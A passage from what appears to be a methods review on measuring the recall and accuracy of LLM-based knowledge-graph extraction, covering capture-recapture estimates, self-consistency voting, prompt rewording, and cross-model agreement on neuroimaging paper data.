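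*N* × *pq* ÷ (*pq* + *c*).

When *c* is positive, the estimated total is too small, so recall looks too high. Here are three cases in which the extractors' results give the same estimate of recall:

| Facts in the text | A | B | Both | Estimated total | Estimated recall, A and B combined | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, found independently | 80 | 70 | 56 | 100 | 94% | 94% |
| The same 100, plus 30 that neither can find | 80 | 70 | 56 | 100 | 94% | 72% |
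| 100 easy and 100 hard | 120 | 120 | 90 | 160 | 94% | 75% |

In the last row, each extractor finds 90% of the easy facts and 30% of the hard ones. The extractors are independent within each group, but mixing easy and hard facts is enough to make the estimate inaccurate. The problem cannot be detected from the counts in either of the last two rows.

Work on the size of the web suggests how large this bias can be. As *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) recounts, Lawrence and Giles estimated the number of indexable pages in 1998 from the overlap between six search engines. They warned that their figure was a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. In 2004, Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data with a method that allowed some pages to be easier to find than others, and their total was about 2.5 times as large. If the 100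 facts in the example were really 250, the recall of the combined set would be 38%.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. Suppose A and B each also return ten false triples, all different. The estimated total becomes 90 × 80 ÷ 56, or about 129. Even without false triples, if a program fails to match six of the shared facts because their wording differs, the overlap falls to 50 and the estimate rises from 100 to 112. So the triples need checking, merging and matching by meaning before counting. Two extractors with different strengths, such as one that reads tables well and one that reads prose well, would also overlap less than independence predicts, which would make the estimate too high.

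### Uses of the overlap estimate

Researchers have rarely applied this estimate to triples from a fixed set of documents. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) uses a fairly similar method on overlapping networks of causes and effects, but it estimates how many causal relations exist rather than how many a text contains.

A closer parallel is a search for particular items in a large collection. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, wanted to know how many contracts on the betting site Polymarket concerned Africa or Latin America. In a random sample of 2,000, a keyword search found 49 and a classifier that went by meaning found 56, with 30 in common. Adegbenro used Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias that matters in small samples:

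(49 + 1) × (56 + 1) ÷ (30 + 1) − 1 = 90.9.

The 95% interval for the total number of contracts is 77.7 to 104.2. The two methods together found 75, so about 16 would remain undiscovered and the combined recall would be 83%. But the interval covers only chance variation, and Adegbenro warns that the two methods tend to find the same contracts. The estimate is therefore useful for diagnosis but does not prove completeness.

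The most useful step was to read the 26 contracts that the keyword search had missed. All but two were about sports or otherwise out of scope. Among the civic contracts of interest, the search had found six out of seven, and the one it missed belonged to a group about Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that a known bug had already affected. In a separate audit that gave more weight to contracts with more money at stake, the original pipeline, bug included, had captured only 63% of the value of the important civic contracts. Facts in a knowledge graph can differ just as much in importance, so a recall figure that counts them equally would hide the loss of a few crucial ones.

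The statistician Anne Chao devised a version for more than two extractors or many runs of one. It estimates the number of undiscovered facts as *f*₁² ÷ 2*f*₂, where *f*₁ is the number of facts found exactly once and *f*₂ the number found exactly twice. Suppose several runs yield 90 different correct facts, of which 12 appeared once and 9 twice. The estimate is 144 ÷ 18, or 8 more facts, for a total of 98. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this method to estimate how many useful prompt changes its search had not found. It treats the total as a minimum that covers only what the same search could find. That restriction is severe for repeated runs of one extractor, because facts that its prompt or model always misses do not affect the estimate.

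*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* describes tests of estimators of this kind on eight Wikidata classes with known totals. The estimates converged on the true number of missing entities for five of the classes. The estimated total can be too large when one contributor adds many entities at once, because many entities are then seen only once. An extractor that returns a long list of triples found by no other extractor could have the same effect.

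### Reading whole passages

The most direct way to estimate recall is to have people read a random sample of passages in full and list every fact in scope. Ideally, they do this before seeing the extractor's triples, because a plausible list may discourage them from looking further. Sengupta and colleagues did a small version of this when they reread ten drug leaflets.

Recall should be estimated from passages that contain the fact being extracted. *An automated domain-independent text reading, interpreting and extracting approach* (2021) notes that dividing by all the articles in a collection makes recall too low, because many never mention the quantity in question. The study therefore used 50 random articles that had been confirmed by hand to contain it. It counted an article as a success if the program extracted any value, even a wrong one, so its measure is more lenient than standard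 recall, which counts only correct values.

*Ovarian Stainology*, a database of how ovarian tumours react to laboratory stains, used a much stricter standard. Pathologists reviewed 76 random abstracts and 57 figures resembling tables. They marked an extraction as complete only if it included every relevant pair of tumour and stain, with no errors. This standard is easy to apply, but the share of complete extractions is not comparable with recall. If an extractor finds each pair 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it will find all six pairs in only about 53% of abstracts that contain six.

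The pathologists' sample came from items that the system had already labelled as containing relevant data, so it could not reveal facts in the items it had wrongly set aside. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), on document search, deals with this by sampling from both the retrieved and the unretrieved documents. The same design works for triples. Suppose an extractor returned triples for 2,000 passages and nothing for 8,000, and people read 100 of each:

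| Passages | Correct facts found, per 100 | Facts missed, per 100 | Found, scaled up | Missed, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 with triples | 300 | 50 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| 8,000 without triples | 0 | 5 | 0 | 400 |

Recall is 6,000 ÷ 7,400, or 81%. Reading only the passages with triples would have given 86%. The 81% estimate is also imprecise, because the second row multiplies only five missed facts by 80. If such misses occur independently, the number of missed facts in those 8,000 passages could plausibly be anywhere from about 130 to 930, so recall could be between 76% and 84% even if the first row is exact.

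It also helps to record what kind of information is missing. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* reports a human check of Elicit, an AI research assistant, on three items from each of 30 papers. Elicit found all the relevant data in 80 of the 90 cases. In six others it missed something but added nothing wrong. Four of these six concerned the item specific to that review, although that item made up only a third of all cases. The other two concerned the study's participants, and none concerned its design. Someone who mainly needed the review-specific item would not see this weakness in an average over all three items.

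Human reviewers also miss facts. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, physicians reviewing breast cancer records captured 11 survival events, while a language model captured 41. The paper suggests that tired reviewers focus on the obvious fields and miss deaths mentioned elsewhere in a record. Some of the model's extra events may be mistakes, since its overall accuracy was 90.8%, but that error rate would not normally explain such a large gap. The model missed more than the physicians did on cancer staging, which requires combining several pieces of information. It left the stage blank in 12.2% of cases, compared with 3.1% for the physicians.

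A human reader's list of facts is a better answer key after someone compares it with the extractor's output and rereads the passage wherever the two differ. The overlap between the two lists also gives a capture-recapture estimate of how many facts both missed. A person and a model probably miss fewer of the same facts than two models do, though both can miss a fact in a badly worded sentence.

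## Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Running one extractor several times may help to identify the triples it gets wrong, but reveals little about the facts it always misses. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so a second run on the same passage can produce different triples. Most runs should find a fact that the passage states plainly, whereas the model's guesses should vary from run to run. The share of runs that return a triple may therefore indicate how likely that triple is to be right, and calculating this share requires no labels or second model.

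### Counting how often a triple recurs

The idea comes from self-consistency, a method that samples several answers to a question and keeps the most common one. As *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) points out, this suits simple answers such as a number or a label, but not whole graphs. Two runs will rarely produce identical graphs, so it makes more sense to vote on each triple:

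1. Run the extractor *k* times on the same passage, at a temperature above zero so that the outputs can differ.
2. Merge triples that state the same fact in different words.
3. For each merged triple, divide the number of runs that returned it by *k*.
4. Keep the triple if this share reaches a chosen threshold.

Zhang and colleagues used 50 runs and a threshold of 60% for their medical abstracts. Here is a smaller, invented example, with five runs on the Marie Curie sentence:

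| Triple | Runs | Share, exact wording | Share, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 100% | 100% |
| (Marie Curie, is married to, Pierre) | 1, 4 | 40% | 100% |
| (Pierre, is husband of, Marie Curie) | 2, 5 | 40% | merged with the row above |
| (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre) | 3 | 20% | merged with the row above |
| (Pierre, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 80% | 80% |
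| (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry) | 3 | 20% | 20% |

The model extracted the marriage in every run but never used the same wording more than twice, so a vote on exact wording would drop it. Merging different wordings of the same fact before the vote fixes this. With or without merging, the vote correctly drops the chemistry prize and wrongly keeps Pierre's prize, which the sentence does not state.

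Merging too freely causes the opposite problem. If a program treated 65,718 and 78,155 as equivalent answers for Volvo's income, it would count a real disagreement as unanimous support.

Three runs may be enough to choose between a few fixed options. *LELA* (2026) tested voting on entity linking, which means matching a name in a text to the right database entry, and accuracy levelled off at three samples. Estimating how often a triple recurs takes more runs. If an extractor would return a triple in 40% of a very large number of runs, the triple still has a 32% chance of appearing in at least three of five runs, and so passing a 60% threshold. Its chance of appearing in at least 30 of 50 runs is only about 0.3%.

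A stricter threshold can also remove most of the correct output. In *TRACE-CTI*, Valletta, Longo and colleagues (2026) used six set-ups to label sentences about cyberattacks with the attackers' techniques. Accepting every label that at least one set-up proposed gave a precision of 25.3% and a recall of 88.2%. Accepting only the labels that all six proposed raised precision to 90.6% but cut recall to 16.3%. The set-ups used three families of model, so they probably differed more than repeated runs would. Valletta and colleagues do not count repeated runs of one set-up as separate support.

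### Three sessions with the same prompt

In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested repeated extraction on 36 studies of sepsis treatment. In each of three sessions, they asked three models to extract 504 background items, such as study design, and 208 outcome items, such as the number of deaths, from the papers. Human reviewers checked the answers against data that people had extracted.

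| Model | Background: consistent | Background: no error | Outcomes: consistent | Outcomes: no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 76.3% | 81.6% | 44.8% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89.6% | 92.4% | 65.6% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3% | 90.2% | 56.9% | 27.8% |

All three models were less consistent and less accurate on outcomes than on background items, which fits the idea that consistent answers are more likely to be correct. But on outcomes, Gemini was more consistent than ChatGPT-4o and less than half as accurate. Gemini was consistent on 56.9% of outcome items and accurate on 27.8%. If "consistent" means the same answer in all three sessions, then at least 29% of its outcome items were wrong every time, or about half of the consistent ones. These figures are approximate because the study averages the two percentages differently.

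Most of those repeated errors were probably blanks, since missing values made up 96% of Gemini's outcome errors in the first session. A repeated blank counts as agreement in this study. With triples, there is no vote on a fact that no run returns, so Gemini's result is more a warning about recall than about false triples.

Requiring all sessions to agree would have discarded at least 30% of ChatGPT-4o's correct values for outcome items. It was right on 64.4% of these items in an average session but consistent across sessions on only 44.8%. The study does not report accuracy separately for consistent and inconsistent items, which would best show whether to trust a recurring value.

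A reworded prompt changed Gemini's results far more than repetition did. When the researchers followed the original prompt with a request to find problems in the answer and improve it, Gemini's accuracy on outcomes rose from 27.8% to 63.0%. The confidence intervals are very wide (about 4% to 52% and 41% to 85%), and the same request made little difference to the other two models. But the result suggests that an error can recur each time one prompt is repeated and disappear under another. All three models date from the first half of 2024, so the error rates are out of date.

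### Agreement between different prompts

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compares repetition with rewording more directly. GPT-4o extracted fields such as tax numbers and dates from business invoices and got about 27% of them wrong. Kumar then measured how well various signals separated right values from wrong ones, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

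| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's rating of its own confidence | 0.692 |
| The probability the model assigned to the words it wrote | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five runs of one prompt | 0.744 |
| Agreement between two different prompts | 0.828 |

One of the two prompts asks for a particular field, which makes the model more likely to supply a value even if the invoice has none. The other tells the model to list the values it finds in the invoice, so it is more likely to miss a field than to invent one. Running the first prompt five times only repeats its bias toward filling the field. In *Kastor*, birth-date slots similarly led to invented dates.

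The comparison somewhat favours the two-prompt method. Its score comes from a classifier that Kumar trained on about 1,000 labelled fields, with field type as an extra input, whereas the five-run score is plain agreement. The test set had only 267 fields, so the small gaps at the top of the table may be due to chance. Legibility of the scanned text predicted errors better than either kind of agreement, with an AUC of 0.896, but it would not help with clean digital text.

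For triples, the closest test of agreement between prompts is the system that the DICE research group at Paderborn University built. Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text*, use three prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first builds a set of triples step by step and scores each addition. The second requires triples that follow the schema, with exact quotations as evidence. The third asks for plain triples with few restrictions. A program then keeps any triple that passes at least one of three filters:

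- **Agreement.** At least two prompts returned the triple, and its subject and object closely match words in the text.
- **Evidence.** The triple came with a quotation that contains its subject, relation and object.
- **Surface form.** The subject and object roughly match words in the text.

The researchers tested the system on both parts of *Text2KGBench*, with these F1 scores:

| Set-up | DBpedia-WebNLG | Wikidata-TekGen |
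|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no filters | 65% | 54% |
| Step-by-step and plain prompts, no filters | 68% | 50% |
| All three prompts, no filters | 64% | 52% |
| All three prompts, with filters | 69% | 54% |

With all three prompts, the filters add five points on the first part and two on the second. But leaving out the schema prompt does nearly as well on the first part without any filters, and the step-by-step prompt alone does equally well on the second. The filters seem mostly to remove noise that the schema prompt added. The filters also cut the share of objects with no match in the text from 15% to 5% on the second part, but the share of subjects with no match rose from 10% to 17%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the rise to the lenient third filter.

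None of these comparisons isolates the effect of agreement, because the researchers switched all three filters on or off together. The agreement rule may not have affected the output. The third filter gives a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to any triple whose subject and object match the text as closely as the first filter requires, even if only one prompt returned it. Unless its cutoff is above 0.9 (the paper lists the other settings but not this one), the third filter would accept everything that the agreement filter accepts. A cleaner test would keep the text-matching rules fixed and change only the number of prompts that have to agree.

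### Questions that invite doubt

ChatExtract, an older method, prompts the model with questions about its own answers. Polak and Morgan (2023), in *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*, used it to extract a material, a value and a unit from each relevant sentence. If a sentence had several values, the model first put them in a table. It then answered yes-or-no questions about whether each entry was in the text, with a reminder that the table might contain mistakes. They discarded the sentence if any answer was "no".

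The main test was on bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression. It used 100 sentences containing 179 data points, plus 1,912 sentences that had numbers but no bulk modulus.

| Set-up | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with follow-up questions | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4, without them | 42.7% | 98.9% |
| GPT-3.5, with follow-up questions | 70.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-3.5, without them | 26.5% | 78.2% |
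| GPT-3.5, each question in a new conversation | 70.0% | 54.7% |

For GPT-4, these percentages mean that the questions removed about 220 wrong data points and 20 right ones. Nearly all the wrong ones came from sentences that had no bulk modulus to extract. Where a sentence did have one, precision was at least 99% even without the questions. The method was therefore good at rejecting invented data, but the test does not show that it corrects misread values.

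The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from asking again. The questions repeat the check, but they also suggest that the answer may be wrong, which pushes the model towards "no". Polak and Morgan removed the questions but did not try a neutral wording. The last row of the table suggests that this pressure can make the model reject correct data. Without the earlier conversation for context, GPT-3.5 rejected more correct data, and precision did not improve.

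### Errors that recur every time

The main objection to all these methods is that an extractor can repeat an error as consistently as a correct answer. If it applies the wrong definition of a relation in one run, it will probably do so in every run.

Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, found this in a real extraction task with a recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra. They ran it twice on 200 descriptions of drink-driving and similar offences from Slovak court judgments, and compared the runs with each other and with a human answer key. These are kappa scores for four of the items:

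| Item | Run against run | Model against key | Human against human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance used | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Type of road | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Licence status | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Reason for the police check | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Consistency across runs was a good guide to accuracy for the substance, but not for licence status. When a judgment does not mention the driver's licence, the extractor has to decide whether to assume that it was valid. It can easily make the same assumption in every run and be wrong by the key's convention each time. Part of the problem with the reason for the police check is the category itself, since the human annotators also disagreed about whether erratic driving suggested drunkenness or was a traffic violation in itself.

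Clearer instructions corrected some of these errors. After the researchers revised them, the share of correct values rose from 28% to 66% for licence status and from 40% to 92% for the substance, but fell from 22% to 16% for the reason for the check. More runs under the old instructions would not have revealed which convention the researchers wanted.

Stable errors may also make up a growing share of the errors that remain as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated ones. A detector based on variation had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for the repeated ones. The low scores are close to inevitable because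 repeated errors don't vary between samples. The models answered science and trivia questions from memory, so the proportions may be different when the answer is in a text.

Jourlin (2026), in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, goes further and argues that strong agreement among samples can be a sign of a shared hallucination. The evidence comes from multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, and not from extraction. (Jourlin's system also extracts relations, but the repeated sampling was only for the questions.) A 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-OSS, answered each of 181 hard questions five times, and Jourlin grouped the questions by how far the answers agreed:

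| Agreement | Questions | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 84 | 21.4% |
| 40% to below 80% | 74 | 31.1% |
| Below 40% | 23 | 4.3% |

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Jourlin chose these 181 questions because the models had answered them wrongly when run with almost no randomness. If a model gives nearly the same answer to one of them every time, that answer will usually be the same wrong one, so the selection alone could produce the low score in the first row. The gap between the first two rows (18 correct answers out of 84 against 23 out of 74) is also small enough to be due to chance, and the models scored lowest on the questions with the least agreement.

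Agreement was useful on the full set of 500 questions. Jourlin sent the questions on which a first model's answers disagreed to a second model, and 55.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 52.4% when the same number of questions was chosen at random. High agreement is therefore still some evidence that an answer is right, but a model can also repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

### Changing the source text

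Changing the text instead of the prompt can expose some of these stable errors. A triple that depends on the text should change when the relevant part of the text does. For the Marie Curie sentence, or a longer passage that contains it, three such tests would be:

| Change | Expected result | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "with her husband, Pierre" | The marriage disappears | Another sentence also states it |
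| Give the people invented names | The same facts, with the new names | A new name changes the apparent meaning |
| Shuffle the sentences | The same facts | "She" no longer follows the name it refers to |

Experiments have applied versions of the first two to relation extraction. *Did the Models Understand Documents?* (2023) masks the words that human annotators marked as evidence for a relation, then counts how many of a model's predictions remain unchanged. It also replaces evidence words with their opposites, which should change the relation even though most of the sentence stays the same.

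If a triple survives deletion, the extractor can supply that fact from memory, and so might supply others that the text never stated. But the original triple was still supported if the original text stated the marriage. The test therefore measures how prone the extractor is to hallucinate and doesn't identify which triples to drop.

Renaming entities tests the same tendency without removing any evidence. An extractor that adds the chemistry prize for Marie Curie but not for an invented physicist is probably using background knowledge about Curie. *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations* (2024) replaced the names in Re-DocRED, and performance dropped for both prompted language models and models trained for the task. It suggests this happened because the models could no longer use background knowledge about the entities or clues from names they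 had seen in training. *MemoReason* (2026) reports a similar drop for all nine language models it tested, though the task was answering questions about a document, not extraction.

Scores can drop after renaming for reasons other than memorisation. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026), which replaced names automatically in relation classification tests, warns that the replacements may have changed the meaning of sentences. This is especially likely for relations such as *father* and *mother*, because a new name may imply a different sex. The study also did not check how many names the software failed to replace.

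There is less evidence on shuffling sentences. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) reverses or shuffles the sentences in a passage, but it tests question answering, not extraction. Replacing pronouns with names before shuffling would be safer for extraction, because a changed triple would then be more likely to reflect sensitivity to sentence order than a pronoun separated from the name it refers to.

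Some misreadings would go undetected under all three changes. Suppose an extractor always mistakes the figure in brackets in Volvo's report for the current year's income. If someone swapped the two figures, its answer would change, as an accurate extractor's would, but it would still be wrong.

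## Agreement between models on data from neuroimaging papers

A different model may not repeat the first one's mistakes. If another extractor read the brackets in Volvo's report correctly, the disagreement would expose the error. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may also make errors in the same places. Measuring how often this happens requires a set of known correct answers.

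In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonar Pro and GPT 5.2 each extract 22 variables from 91 papers about the use of AI on brain scans. Each result can be read as a triple of paper, variable and value, such as (paper 12, imaging modality, MRI). The paper and the variable are fixed in advance, so a program only has to compare the values. With open extraction, where the variables aren't fixed, it would first have to work out which triples from different models are about the same thing.

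### The papers and the expert reference

The extracted values come from an earlier benchmark by much the same team, Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*. Every model received the same plain text of each paper and the same prompt, which defined each variable and asked for "not reported" if the paper lacked the information. Three reviewers built the expert reference by consensus. Two people then rechecked every value against the papers, and a third settled their disagreements. Nobody recorded how often the reviewers disagreed at first, so it is hard to tell how many errors the reference contains.

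The researchers sorted the variables into three tiers before analysing agreement. Simple variables, such as the year, the study design and the type of AI, have a few fixed values. Medium ones include the journal, the country and the imaging modality. Complex ones, such as the sample size and the type of validation, require judgement or information from several parts of a paper.

Every answer received two scores. The exact score required a match with the reference after a program had tidied abbreviations and number formats. For the second score, three reviewers decided whether the answer meant the same as the reference. The four models scored between 46.5% and 56.4% on exact matching but between 80.5% and 83.4% on meaning. On one variable, the paper's main performance result, all four scored 0% on exact matching, although they had found the right result in 89% to 98% of papers. Some of the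 mismatches were just a decimal in place of a percentage.

### Accuracy at each level of agreement

Sanlier and colleagues set aside eight items for which all four models answered "not reported", which left 1,994. All four gave the same answer on 910 of these, or 45.6%. For the items with a single most common answer, accuracy was as follows:

| Agreement | Items | Exact accuracy | Accuracy allowing for wording |
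|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 910 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
| Three of four | 330 | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| Two, with the others different | 321 | 29.6% | 72.0% |

Under exact matching, accuracy drops sharply with each step down in agreement. When matching allows for differences in wording, answers with three votes are hardly more accurate than answers with two, and only unanimous answers are clearly more accurate.

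The other 433 items had no single most common answer. The models split two against two on 88 and gave four different answers on 345, but at least one answer had the same meaning as the reference on 96.2% of those 345. Many of these apparent disagreements are probably the same answer in different wordings, because the program that counted votes could merge only simple variants. Merging answers by meaning before the vote, as with the triples about the Curies' marriage, would surely have raised the unanimous share above 45.6%.

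The kind of variable affected accuracy at least as much as the number of votes:

| Exact accuracy | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 88.9% to 92.9% | 47.0% to 63.3% | 2.7% to 15.5% |
| All four agree | 96.6% (506 of 524) | 73.2% (267 of 365) | 38.1% (8 of 21) |
| Three agree | 83.5% (71 of 85) | 56.8% (88 of 155) | 16.7% (15 of 90) |
| Two agree | 72.7% (8 of 11) | 34.4% (45 of 131) | 23.5% (42 of 179) |

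Unanimous answers were more accurate than any single model's answers in every tier, so agreement was evidence of accuracy. But answers that three models agreed on for simple variables were more reliable than answers that four agreed on for medium ones. A rule such as "accept anything unanimous" treats simple and medium variables alike.

The figure for complex variables is very uncertain because the models agreed on only 21 of about 630 such items. The 95% interval for 8 out of 21 runs from about 21% to 59%.

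The 73.2% for medium variables is almost certainly too low. Only 43 of the 910 unanimous answers were still wrong once the reviewers allowed for differences in wording. Even if all 43 were in the medium tier, accuracy there would be 322 out of 365, or 88%. The journal's name probably explains much of the difference. The models agreed with one another on it very closely but matched the reference in only 29% to 34% of papers. It seems much more likely that the reference writes journal titles differently, for example in its use of abbreviations, than that four frontier models misread the same titles.

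### The simulated saving in review effort

Sanlier and colleagues then simulated what a review team could save by trusting agreement. Full manual review of an item counted as 1 unit of effort, a quick check as 0.2 and automatic acceptance as 0. These are the error rates among the items accepted automatically:

| Items accepted automatically | Share of all items | Exact error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, simple variables only | 26.3% | 3.4% |
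| All unanimous | 45.6% | 14.2% |
| At least three agree | 62.2% | 23.0% |

Accepting everything with at least three votes would save the most effort, 62%, but it has the highest error rate. A mixed approach would accept the 910 unanimous items and have a person quickly check the 330 with three votes and fully review the other 754. If a quick check takes 0.2 times the effort of a full review, this would take (330 × 0.2 + 754) ÷ 1,994, or 41%, of the effort of fully reviewing every item, a saving of 59%.

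The weights are assumptions, since nobody timed a reviewer, but the saving stays above 50% for any quick-check weight from 0.1 to 0.5. A bigger worry is that about 90 of the 330 majority answers were wrong even after allowing for differences in wording, and a reviewer doing a quick check may spot such an error without finding the right value. If those 90 each needed a full review as well, the saving would be 54%. The accepted items would still contain the 43 unanimous errors, which nobody would review.

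The study did not test for invented values, so the simulation can't show how well agreement catches them. This is a serious gap for anyone extracting triples. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not reported" in only 26 cases where the reference had a value, compared with 80 to 101 for the other three models, but these counts cover only missed values.

### Accuracy given agreement

A little arithmetic shows why unanimous answers can be less reliable than they look. Suppose two models are both right on a share *R* of the items and give the same wrong answer on a share *S*. They agree on *R* + *S* of the items, so

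accuracy of agreed answers = *R* ÷ (*R* + *S*).

Suppose each model is 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their answers match one time in ten when both are wrong, *S* is only 0.4%. Now suppose their errors are correlated, so that both are wrong on 12% of items and give the same wrong answer on 10% of all items. Each model is still wrong on 20%, so each is wrong alone on 8%. Exactly one is therefore wrong on 8% + 8% = 16%, and both are right on the remaining 72%.

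| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Exactly one right | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3.6% | 2% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0.4% | 10% |
| Agreement rate | 64.4% | 82% |
| Accuracy of agreed answers | 99.4% | 87.8% |

The models are equally accurate in both columns, but in the second they agree more often (82% versus 64%), and their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Someone without gold-standard labels sees only the agreement rate, and would probably find the higher one more reassuring.

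Agreement is also weaker evidence when there are fewer possible wrong answers. Two models that misread a sample size independently will seldom produce the same wrong number. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so *S* rises to the full 4% and the accuracy of agreed answers falls to 94% even with independent errors. A short list of permitted relations has a similar but milder effect.

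### Kappa and the evidence for shared errors

Sanlier and colleagues looked for shared errors by comparing how well the models agreed with one another and with the expert. They used kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each label 80 of 100 papers "deep learning" and agree on 90 papers. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would agree on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of papers. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.69.

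Kappa can be low despite near-perfect agreement when almost every answer is the same. In *From API to Action*, Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026) had four models read 67 trial records about a mild form of electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. On whether a trial used brain stimulation, the models agreed 99.3% of the time, but the average kappa was only 0.50 because of a single differing answer. Three models answered "yes" for 66 trials and "unknown" for the same remaining one, so kappa was 1 for each of the three pairs among them. Llama 4 Maverick answered "yes" for all 67. Its agreement with each of the other models was exactly the level expected by chance for a model that always answers "yes", so kappa was 0 for those three pairs.

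For the neuroimaging papers, kappa among the four models was 0.376, averaged over the variables. It fell to 0.304 when the researchers added the expert as a fifth rater, which added four model-expert pairs to the six pairs of models. If kappa is treated as a plain average over pairs, the model-expert pairs must average about 0.20. So the models agreed with one another much better than with the expert.

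If the models' errors were independent, the models would agree with the expert more often than with each other. In the example above, two models that are each 80% accurate agree with each other on only 64% of items, while each would agree with a perfect expert on 80%. When models agree with one another more than with the expert, they probably share errors, or the expert's labels differ from theirs for some other reason.

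Sanlier and colleagues report that kappa for the type of AI was 0.864 among the models but dropped sharply when the expert was added, because the reference used a different label format. Yet the same four models scored 87% to 91% on that variable in the benchmark by Sulaimanov and colleagues. The accuracy scoring apparently treated as equivalent some labels that the kappa calculation counted as different, so mistakes don't account for all of the fall from 0.376 to 0.304.

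The 43 unanimous errors are better evidence because they remained after reviewers had discounted differences in wording. Each model was wrong in meaning on 17% to 20% of items. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on about two of the 1,994 items, and not always with the same wrong answer. Some of the 43 may be mistakes in the expert's reference answers. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), models unanimously contradicted the official answer on 8.9% of the questions in an image benchmark, which is close to published estimates of the share of its official answers that are wrong. But even if about half of the 43 were the expert's mistakes, the remainder would still be ten times the number expected from independent errors.

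A high agreement rate also doesn't prove accuracy, because models can make the same errors. Young and colleagues compared models' answers about the brain region that each trial targeted, and found that pairs of models agreed on only 48.6% of answers by exact wording. After they merged synonyms such as "M1" and "primary motor cortex", agreement rose to 93.9% on the 33 trials that named a target, and average accuracy on those trials was 90.9%. They conclude that agreement tracks accuracy, but two models that are each right 90.9% of the time should agree on only about 83% of items if their errors are independent. The extra ten points suggest shared errors, though 33 trials is a small sample, and the accuracy figure counts missing answers as errors while the agreement figure leaves them out.

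All four models classed one trial as non-invasive, although it combined mild stimulation through the scalp with electrodes surgically implanted in the brain. Each model supported its answer by quoting the sentence that mentions the implants, so checking that the quotation appears in the source text would not have caught the error. The models agreed on every classification they made for this question, yet they missed the only invasive trial in the collection.

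### Two models in place of two reviewers

In systematic reviews, two people traditionally extract each item separately and compare results, so an obvious alternative is to use two models. The best-known early test is *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, which used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to extract data from publications about prostate cancer trials. Each model was right on about 90% of the 391 test values. They agreed on 342 values, of which 94% were correct. On the 49 where they disagreed, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%, so disagreement was a good guide to which values needed human checking.

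At 94%, the models still shared about 20 errors, compared with about four at most if their errors were independent. Nearly all were omissions. The agreed values had a precision of 100% and a recall of 92%, so when both models supplied a value it was almost always right, but they overlooked some of the same facts. This is encouraging if the main concern is false triples, at least with clearly reported trial data.

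When the two models disagreed, the researchers also showed each one the other's answer. The models then agreed on 25 of the 49 disputed values, and 76% of those 25 were correct. The values they had agreed on from the start were much more reliable, partly because they were easier. Agreement reached this way should probably be recorded separately, since the two readings are no longer independent.

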